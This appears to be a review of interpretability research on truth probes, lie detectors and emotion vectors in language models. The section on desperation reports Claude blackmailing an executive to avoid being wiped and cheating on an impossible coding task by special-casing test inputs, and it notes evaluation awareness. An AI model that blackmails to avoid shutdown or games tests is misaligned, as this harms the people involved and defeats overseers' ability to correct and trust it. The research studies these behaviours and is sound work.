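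The loss does not refer to truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that exactly one version of each pair has, such as being what most people would say. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem in terms of salience. Subtracting the averages removes the largest difference between the versions, "Yes" versus "No", but the next largest difference may not be knowledge.

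### The word "not"

Probes trained with labels can fail on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks on activations to tell true statements from false ones, using only affirmative statements such as "Penguins can fly". In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested these probes on statements containing "not". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had seen some other negated sentences in training. CCS was not robust to negation either. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences, such as whether "Paris" and "France" belong together.

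Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler data. They wrote sets of short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, with a fixed template for each set. They studied three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To choose where to read activations, they gave a model two prompts that differed in one word, making the last statement true in one ("Toronto is in Canada") and false in the other ("Chicago is in Canada"). They then copied activations from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, one token and layer at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, made the model more likely to label the false statement as true, so they took their readings there.

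Their main probe was the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. For held-out examples from the training dataset, they corrected it for covariance, which gives the Fisher discriminant. On other datasets they used the plain mean difference, which transferred about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models. Fixed templates leave little variation within each class for a covariance correction to remove, which may explain why the plain mean difference was competitive here, while Sadeghi and Becker found mean-difference probes weak on TruthfulQA.

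Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the probes merely measured how probable a text is. For affirmative statements about cities, the truth label correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". The researchers also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable one. These probes did well on affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two are negatively correlated. Text probability is a poor explanation for the results of probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", which classified more than 95% of the Spanish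 translations correctly in the two larger models, whichever fitting method the researchers used.

### A direction that flips with negation

Adding negated statements to the training data improved transfer to other negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why with two directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

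Here μ is the average activation over the dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but among negated statements the false ones lie further. Both directions are estimated from labelled statements by ordinary least squares.

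The false statement "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" has τ = −1 and p = +1, so its activation differs from the average by −t_G − t_P. Its true negation, "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'", has τ = +1 and p = −1, so its activation differs by +t_G − t_P. Negation changes the sign of the t_G part but not the t_P part. If t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.5), a mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, or (1, 1.5). One trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements points along t_G, because the t_P parts cancel. The table gives both probes' scores, measured from each dataset's average.

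| Statement about "dos" | Label | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| means "two" | true | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| means "enemy" | false | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| does not mean "two" | false | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |
| does not mean "enemy" | true | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |

The affirmative probe separates the first two statements perfectly but ranks the last two in the wrong order. In general, it gives a true negated statement a score of (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|². It therefore ranks negated statements correctly when t_G is longer than t_P, ranks them backwards when t_P is longer, and can't separate them when the two have the same length.

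All three cases seem to occur within a single model. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for affirmative and negated sentences in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and the same later still. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on affirmative facts from layer 4, but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, they ranked the negated statements correctly. A researcher who chose the layer only by accuracy on affirmative facts could therefore have chosen layer 4.

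The sign of t_P depends only on whether the two things mentioned belong together, because it is the same for "means two" and "does not mean two". It therefore behaves like the "close association" between words that Marks and Tegmark had suggested as an alternative to truth. On this reading, the early probes failed under negation because they mixed a truth signal with an association signal.

In LLaMA-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that scores along t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. They also trained a classifier on the scores along t_G and along a direction for negation itself. It averaged 94% accuracy on topics it had not seen, about the same as logistic regression, and it also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". It needed the second score because the best threshold on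 t_G differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements. A small difference in score between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" therefore does not show a difference in truth.

The two directions are also only part of what a probe can use. Together they account for about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. After Bürger and colleagues removed both, a probe could still separate true from false affirmative statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe can therefore be highly accurate on one topic without relying on a general truth direction.

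*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested how CCS handles negation, using pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. Its contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. If the probe gives agreement with the safe statement 0.85 and agreement with the harmful one 0.88, the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77. In the larger models, the index differed by only 0.07 on average between negated pairs and a set that also included reworded ones, but by 0.32 when the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The probe's consistency evidently depended on the word "not" and didn't come from sentence structure alone. But accuracy exceeded 62.5% in only about half of the larger models' layers. A direction for socially acceptable opinions would also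 pass this test without measuring truth.

### Lies, personas and longer conversations

Tests on simple statements can't show whether a probe measures truth or what the speaker believes. Bürger and colleagues also had LLaMA-3-8B play roles in 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent must sell a house with a hidden termite problem. Of the 208 replies, the researchers kept 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths and left out the rest, many because they were ambiguous. Their classifier, trained only on simple statements, was right about 94% of the time on the replies they kept. Logistic regression was right 79% of the time, although the two had done equally well on new topics.

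In this scenario the lie contradicts both the facts and what the agent knows. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues separated the two by giving models personas, such as a conspiracy theorist, whose beliefs contradict reality. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, checked them by hand and scored them with eight probes from earlier work. Many of the probes failed, particularly when correct answers were compared with incorrect ones under the same persona prompt. Bürger, a co-author, had earlier argued for a general truth direction. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Alan Cooney similarly concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

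How well a truth probe transfers also depends on the format of the conversation. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements transferred well to short conversations that end in a lie. Its wider tests, which included lies earlier in the conversation, cast doubt on whether this holds across formats. Adding a fixed closing instruction to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved transfer significantly. But the instruction also changes what the model processes, so the improved score doesn't show what the activation at the same place would contain without it.

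### Recall as a rival explanation

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which is that probes detect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" can use the link to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly. It may use the same link to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" incorrectly. For an obscure person, the model has no strong link and may produce a plausible city instead.

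Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual prompts each. LLaMA got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error an "associated hallucination" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an "unassociated hallucination" if it wasn't. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC of several measures for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

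| Measure | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

In LLaMA, a subject's page views separated correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, even though page views require no access to the model. A probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers may therefore get much of its accuracy from how well known the subjects are. Unassociated errors made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular. Associated errors were more common for popular subjects, where users are perhaps least likely to suspect a mistake.

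Cheang and colleagues used attention from the subject to define the two groups of errors, so the groups differ partly by construction. They acknowledge this, but point out that corrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token gave the same pattern. The probes' scores of 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors are also above chance, so some information about correctness remains. Their main analysis reads the activations from which a model produces its answer, whereas Marks and Tegmark read them after a complete statement. A model could evaluate a finished claim in a way that is not yet visible when it produces one.

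These results are stronger evidence against the probes tracking truth than against their tracking belief. If a model takes Obama to have been born in Chicago, a good probe for what the model believes should give that answer a high score. A probe for what the model recalls should do the same. The two should differ on false statements about familiar things, such as a claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. Marks and Tegmark's probes classified many such statements as false, which familiarity with the subject can't explain. A comparison between what the model recalls and what the statement claims could explain it, but that comparison is already close to a judgement of truth.

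### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic, including "not", "and" and "or", and stays the same when a sentence is reworded.
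- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the role a belief would have, when it works out what to output.

A single score can't show that any of these conditions holds. Scores from many texts can provide evidence for the first three, but to test whether the model uses what the probe measures, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

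Accuracy is the easiest condition to test and the least informative. The test questions must have settled answers, and such answers also tend to be easy to verify online and widely accepted, so an accurate probe may track one of those properties instead of truth. Coherence can be tested without settled answers, since a model should reject "the number of stars in the Milky Way is neither even nor odd" whatever the number is. But many properties other than truth are coherent, as CCS showed. Classification accuracy is also a weak test of coherence. Suppose a probe gives two true statements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and gives 0.8 to the sentence that joins them with "and". All three are correctly above 0.5, but the probabilities are incoherent because the combined sentence can't be more probable than either part. Raw scores are not probabilities, so a researcher would have to calibrate them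 before running this check.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat the different directions for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against a single belief representation, under their uniformity criterion. Bürger and colleagues' t_G addresses this objection because it separates true from false statements of both kinds, though Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of statement could reveal further structure.

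To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark added each one to the activations of false Spanish translations and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for real true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction trained on city statements scored 0.77, while the logistic regression direction trained on the same data scored only 0.13. But the mean-difference direction trained on probable and improbable text scored 0.70, even though it had classified truth badly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations. The experiment also covers only one narrow task, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein would want an intervention on the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep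 people dry" to make it give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

Transfer is the best evidence against all these doubts. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers can't have learned Spanish vocabulary or the style of a translation exercise from its training data. If it still separates correct translations from incorrect ones, it must be measuring a property that the two datasets share, and they share few. Marks and Tegmark also report that transfer improves with model size, as expected if larger models form more abstract concepts. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several model families.

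This is good evidence against explanations based on wording, topic or text probability. But transfer can rule out a rival explanation only when the test includes texts for which that explanation and truth predict different probe scores. The statements about numbers and Spanish words contain no popular errors, and Marks and Tegmark accept that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". TruthfulQA contains popular errors, but Sadeghi and Becker used it both to fit and to test their truthfulness directions. A harder test would be to fit a probe on settled facts and then use it to score popular misconceptions that the model labels false when prompted. If the probe scored the misconceptions as high as true statements, it would be measuring what people commonly say.

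## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, read token by token

Researchers usually take a truth probe's score once, at the end of a statement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by scoring every token of whole conversations for 171 emotions. The scores followed whatever emotion was relevant to the words the model was reading or about to write, and that emotion could belong to the user, a character in a story or Claude. A high "desperate" score on a word Claude writes therefore doesn't show that Claude is desperate. Yet when the researchers pushed activations along the "desperate" vector, the model became much more likely to cheat on a programming task or to blackmail someone in a test.

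### From stories to vectors

For each of the 171 emotion words, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a vector built from the stories can't simply detect the word "afraid", but it could still detect stock phrases. In the paper's random samples, characters wipe their hands on their jeans in two of the five stories for "nervous" and in one each for "guilty" and "desperate".

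The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its residual-stream activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m_e is the average for emotion e and m̄ is the average over all 171 emotions, the vector for e starts out as

v_e = m_e − m̄.

Each emotion vector is a mean difference, with all the emotions together as the comparison group. Whatever the stories have in common, such as being fiction, cancels out. The "angry" vector therefore points toward an angry story from the average emotional story, rather than from calm prose. The average story is fairly unhappy. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, the two largest were fear and overwhelm, with 41 words, and despair and shame, with 32, while exuberant joy had 20.

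Scores along these vectors sometimes moved for reasons that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this problem, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found their principal components, or main directions of variation. They took enough components to cover half of the variance and removed each one from every emotion vector. For a component u of length 1, the step is

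v′ = v − (v·u)u.

The two-coordinate example from the section on truthfulness and sentiment shows how projecting out the main components can help. Shared noise made the activations vary mostly along (0.71, 0.71), and the mean difference was (2, 0). Removing the noise direction from the mean difference leaves (1, −1), which is almost the discriminant direction, (1, −0.98). This step can therefore have much of the same effect as a covariance correction, but only for noise that is also prominent in neutral dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced some of the fluctuation between tokens and that their main findings held without it. They think the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

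The researchers point out that the same method would produce vectors for hunger or physical soreness, so the existence of an "afraid" vector is not evidence of fear. The method is also not specific to Claude. *Gemotions* applies it to Gemma4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, with ten stories per topic instead of twelve.

### Checking the scale

Unless they say otherwise, Sofroniew and colleagues take scores from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The units vary between analyses, and some use the cosine between an activation and the vector. In the paper's coloured transcripts, a score of 1 corresponds to the 99th percentile of absolute scores across the emotion vectors on that transcript. A bright red word in an unemotional conversation can therefore have a lower raw score than a pale one in an emotional conversation. For one later analysis, the researchers instead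 subtracted the average over more than 6,000 transcripts and divided by the standard deviation, so those scores can be compared between conversations.

To check the vectors' names, the researchers searched a large collection of documents and chats for the passages that scored highest on each vector, and these passages illustrated the right emotions. They also wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. The matching vectors scored high just before the model's reply. The "loving" vector also scored high at that point on all 12 messages, including the one from a user whose coworker had stolen credit for a project. The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency to reply with empathy.

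A scale should also put degrees of an emotion in the right order. The researchers tested this with prompts that differ only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol a user has taken for back pain. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the paper, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose became dangerous. The test covers only a few templates and shows the order of scores within a template. It doesn't show that equal scores in two unrelated conversations represent equal amounts of fear.

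The 171 axes also overlap heavily, because the vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. A token that scores high on "afraid" will usually score high on "scared" and "nervous" too, so a profile of 171 scores contains much less than 171 separate pieces of evidence. Two principal components account for 26% and 15% of the variation among the vectors. The first correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how aroused it makes people. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since a simple model of word meanings might give a similar picture.

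### The same words in different contexts

In one test, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The next sentence is the same in both versions and describes an anniversary party with close friends and live music. At the word "hard" or "good", the "happy" scores differ most in the early layers. In the party sentence, the early layers show little difference, but the late layers give higher "happy" scores in the "good" version. This gap is largest at the word "throwing", stays small through the rest of the sentence, and widens again just before the model's reply.

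Another user writes that they feel great, have just taken Tylenol, and no longer have any pain. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, in the other. At the digit where the versions differ, the early layers show no systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" score is higher for the larger dose, both on the user's words and at the start of the reply. The user expresses only relief, so the score can't be measuring the user's expressed emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation.

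They also compared users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not. How early the scores reflect the negation depends on the token. At the emotion word, both versions score similarly in early layers, and the negated version drops to nearly zero only in late layers. At the word "now", which ends the user's statement, the scores already differ in early layers. Just before the reply, both the emotion and the effect of the negation appear only in later layers. Scoring the emotion word in an early layer would therefore indicate fear even when the user denies being afraid. Truth probes read in early layers failed on negation in a similar way.

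In the late layers, the emotion scores on a pronoun can reflect the emotion of the person it refers to. In 16 scenarios, two people have different emotions, and a later sentence refers to both. When "her" refers to a calm friend, the "calm" score on that word starts low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stays low. The word "her" doesn't itself convey calm, so the model has retrieved information about the friend from earlier in the text.

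### The colon before the reply

In the study's format, the word "Assistant" and a colon mark the start of the model's turn. The colon is the last token the model processes before it starts writing, so it is a natural place to look for the tone of the reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone. In one, a user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. In another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Across emotions and messages, the scores at the end of the user's text barely correlated with those at the colon (r = 0.11), and the "loving" score was higher at the colon in every case.

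They then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the scores over those tokens. The scores at the colon predicted these averages better (r = 0.87) than the scores at the punctuation mark that ended the user's message (r = 0.59). Squaring these correlations shows that the colon scores account for 76% of the variance in the averages and the punctuation scores for 35%.

The researchers conclude that the colon carries a prepared emotional tone into the reply. This is plausible, but they measured the reply's emotion by its average score on the same vectors, not by a reader's judgement. A vector that scores high in every reply, as "loving" may, also raises the correlation without helping to distinguish replies. The exact figures probably also depend on the choice of emotions. If all three correlations came from the same scores, values of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the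 third to about 0.586. The reported 0.59 is right at that limit, so the analyses probably used different sets of scores.

### Whose emotion a token carries

The scores mostly reflect the user's emotion or situation on the user's turn and the tone of the reply on the model's turn. Sofroniew and colleagues call the vectors "local", by which they mean that a score follows the emotion that matters for understanding the present phrase and predicting the next one. It does not persistently track the state of any one character, in their account, including the Assistant, the character Claude plays.

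The researchers ranked over 6,000 test conversations by each vector's average score on the Assistant's tokens and examined the top fifty. In one transcript, a user asks about a contract that they forgot to attach. The "surprised" score is minimal on the request but jumps in Claude's reasoning at phrases such as "There's no file". This looks like a reaction by the Assistant. But in another transcript, Claude writes a monologue for a fictional AI that has begun to pursue its own goals, and the "guilty" score is high throughout the speech. In a third, a user asks whether it is safe to mix cocaine and alcohol. The "afraid" score is high where the reply describes heart attacks and strokes, and the "desperate" score is high where it recommends a helpline. That recommendation is calmly worded, and the person who might be desperate is someone other than the Assistant. The researchers picked these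 cases from the top of a ranking, so the cases show what high scores can mean but not how often each meaning occurs.

A person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the emotion vectors show no comparable persistence. That may be because a language model doesn't need to carry an emotion at every token, since its attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens whenever it becomes relevant. A series of replies with the same emotional tone could result from the model retrieving the same information each time, without any lasting state in between.

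To find out how the model distinguishes speakers, the researchers generated dialogues in which a human and an AI had randomly assigned emotions. They built separate vectors for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was. The vector for the human's anger during the human's turn was very similar to the one for the AI's anger during the AI's turn. Both were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the non-speaking party's anger. Replacing the human and the AI with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern. So the model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other one, and the researchers found no vectors specific to the Assistant.

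The vectors from the stories are closer to those for the present speaker than to those for the other speaker. On the 12 messages with an implied emotion, the story vectors and the present-speaker vectors gave similar scores (average r² = 0.66), though they agreed much less for "calm" and "loving". To score the user's anger while Claude is talking, a researcher would need the vector for the other speaker's anger, because the score on the ordinary "angry" vector could be near zero even if the model represented the user's anger.

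The vectors for the other speaker's emotions also seem to include the present speaker's reaction to them. When the researchers steered the model with the present speaker's "afraid" vector after the greeting "Hi, Claude", it wrote that it did not know what to do and needed help. With the other speaker's "afraid" vector, it assured the user that they were safe. The present speaker's vectors closest to the one for the other speaker's anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". Sofroniew and colleagues warn that some of these links may come from the dialogues, since the model that wrote them may have been better at portraying emotional exchanges it considered natural.

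### A good classifier that failed as an axis

The local scores do not rule out another direction that represents a speaker's emotion at every token, even while the speaker is busy with something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one using five kinds of generated text, each opening with a description of what a character feels. They fitted a single logistic regression to activations from the character's turns in all five kinds, to identify which of 15 emotions the opening described. Chance accuracy is 6.7%. The table gives the accuracy on the held-out tenth of the data.

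| What the character does after the opening | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes or tells a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 82.6% |

In the table, the probe does slightly better on hidden emotions than on open ones, but it may not be detecting private feelings. When the researchers ran it over a large set of natural documents, as they had done with the story vectors, the scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe may have overfitted to peculiarities of the training data.

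Both results can be true because a 15-way classifier only has to score the right option highest. It can do that even when the differences between scores are tiny and have incidental causes, as long as the same causes recur in the test set. The held-out texts came from the same five sets of instructions as the training texts, so they probably shared many of the same quirks.

The low accuracy for neutral topics may indicate what the probe learned. In that condition, the researchers added a newly written opening to existing everyday dialogues, so the character's lines could not contain any trace of the emotion. Accuracy was roughly twice as high in the other four conditions, where a model wrote the lines after being told the emotion and could have left hints in the wording, even when instructed to hide the feeling. But the 38.6% accuracy for neutral topics is still far above chance, so some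 information from the opening evidently reached the tokens of an unrelated conversation.

The failure on natural documents doesn't rule out a lasting state. Few documents begin by stating a feeling that the speaker then conceals, so a direction for concealed feelings might rarely activate on natural documents. Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest that the model could store such a state in a non-linear form, or in the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier tokens, and a linear probe on the residual stream could miss either.

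### Deflected emotions

The researchers also used mean differences to look for hidden emotion. For 15 emotions, they generated 100 dialogues for each pairing of a real emotion with a different displayed one, 21,000 in all. In one dialogue, Cameron has missed a promotion for the third time and is privately desperate, but calmly tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. The researchers computed the vector for each real emotion by averaging over all the dialogues in which a speaker conceals it.

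The "anger" version scored highest on passages in which people said they were not angry, or that everything was okay, in situations where they might well have been upset. A measure of concealed anger should score high wherever an angry person keeps quiet, so Sofroniew and colleagues called these "emotion deflection" vectors. Steering supported the name. In one story, David is afraid of a man who has threatened to kill him over a debt. With the fear-deflection vector added, he said, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." The deflection vectors had little in common with the story vectors for the same emotions, and kept about 80% of their length after the researchers removed nearly everything the story vectors could account for.

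When users insulted Claude, it typically replied calmly. Those replies scored high on "anger deflection" but not on the ordinary "angry" vector. The researchers argue against interpreting this as suppressed anger, because steering with the deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects on how often the model resorted to blackmail. They would have expected internal anger to increase blackmail at high enough strengths. This argument is not very strong, because the ordinary "angry" vector increased blackmail only at low strengths and then reduced it. Some strongly positive messages also scored high on the deflection vectors, which the researchers could not explain. Given the top passages and the replies to insults, it is safer to describe a high score as "a calm or evasive reply where anger would be plausible" than as "hidden anger".

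### Scores and preferences

To test whether emotion scores correlate with the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They calculated an Elo rating for each activity from these choices. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion scores on the tokens describing that activity.

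The "blissful" scores correlated with the ratings at 0.71 and the "hostile" scores at −0.74, but a single score can still be a poor guide to an activity's rating. The activity with the highest rating, openly admitting uncertainty or possible error, had a "blissful" score of 0.004. Working on something "genuinely boring" scored higher, at 0.023, but its rating was in the bottom third. The name "blissful" may also be too specific. How well a vector's scores predicted preference correlated with how pleasant the emotion was (r = 0.76), so the scores may have mainly measured pleasantness.

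The researchers then added emotion vectors to the activations on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the change in ratings closely tracked (r = 0.85) the original correlation between each vector's scores and preference.

The vectors added in the preference test were half as long as a typical activation (a strength of 0.5), which is enough to change what the model takes an activity to be. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3 and asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the answer left out the fraud and described making someone's day brighter. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misreading an option rather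 than liking it more.

The emotion vectors' correlations with preference were about the same across layers, but steering with the vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

In a test scenario with invented emails, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that a company is about to wipe and replace. Alex learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for this test, because the final version was too aware of being evaluated to blackmail anyone.

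The "desperate" score first rose sharply on an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair secret. It rose again when Alex reasoned about the shutdown, which was minutes away, and considered blackmail. The score was therefore high for two different characters' desperation in one transcript. The researchers also wrote six variations of the scenario and ran each 50 times. The variations that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores even at the colon, before Alex had written anything, though six variations is a small sample for a correlation.

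In another task, the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can. The speed tests happened to use evenly spaced numbers, so the model could pass by detecting such lists and applying a formula, a shortcut that would give wrong sums for some other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed in one scenario and cheated in this task, with steering at a twentieth of the typical activation length.

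| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70% as steering went from strongly against "desperate" to strongly toward it. Even the strongest steering was much weaker than in the preference test, so confusion is a less likely explanation.

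Pleasant and unpleasant emotions sometimes had the same effect, as steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering strongly toward "angry" also reduced it, because the model then exposed the affair to the entire company and lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning showed fewer moral reservations. In a separate test of whether Claude agrees with users too readily, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher.

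When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model's reasoning on the list task contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they steered toward "desperate", it cheated just as often, but its text showed no clear sign of emotion. So a vector can affect behaviour in ways that a reader of the transcript wouldn't notice. Anthropic suggests monitoring the scores during training and deployment as an early warning of misbehaviour, and Luo Lab, in its commentary *how emotions affect llms*, also sees potential for "a kind of psychiatric monitoring". But an alarm triggered by a high score on any single token would have many false positives, since it would also go off when the model read a desperate email or recommended a helpline.

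### Before and after assistant training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the cosine between each emotion vector and the activation at the colon before and after this second stage. The average cosine for "brooding" rose from −0.014 to 0.027, and those for "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable" also rose. The average for "playful" fell from −0.002 to −0.030, and those for "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" also fell. The researchers describe this as a shift toward low-energy and less positive emotions.

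Much of the shift seems to come from a change in the baseline. The shifts on neutral questions correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally charged ones, so training moved the scores in nearly the same way whatever the user had asked. Any general change in the activation at the colon could have a similar effect, and the second stage might cause one, for example, by training the model on conversations in this format. The researchers also used the same vectors for both models, which assumes that each vector keeps its meaning through training.

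The replies provide some independent support. When asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the earlier model said it would accept the decision, while the finished model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The finished model also scored much higher on "brooding" for that question. But a few replies aren't enough to show what the average shift means on a neutral question.

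### Functional emotions and human emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions". They mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that this does not imply subjective experience, and Anthropic also says that none of the findings show whether language models feel anything.

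The researchers derived the vectors from invented stories rather than Claude's ordinary conversations, which may be one reason the vectors apply equally to every character. They acknowledge that their method could have missed representations that belong only to the Assistant or that persist across a conversation. They add that many other representations presumably contribute to behaviour as complex as blackmail.

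*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the claim of functional emotions with research on emotions in biological systems and finds partial support for it, with two main reservations. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the study of Claude found a consistent, discrete representation for each emotion. The second reservation is that the vectors influence Claude's output but don't produce the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in biological systems.

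The second reservation fits the evidence, since the experiments measured what the model wrote and chose, and none tested for that kind of reorganization. The first is harder to assess because the consistency comes partly from the method. Averaging 1,200 stories gives one vector per emotion word, however much the individual stories differ. A fairer comparison with brain recordings would measure how much the activations for "angry" vary from one story to the next.

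## The Assistant Axis and persona vectors, followed through a conversation

Emotion scores in Claude mostly tracked the current phrase, but a chatbot's character should last a whole conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured whether it does. They built a direction that separates a model's default Assistant character from hundreds of other characters, then scored the model's replies along it turn by turn. Scores fell when users talked about emotional problems or AI consciousness, and low scores correlated with more harmful answers. But a reply's topic, style and language can also change its score, so a fall alone doesn't show that the model has left the Assistant character.

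### From 275 characters to one axis

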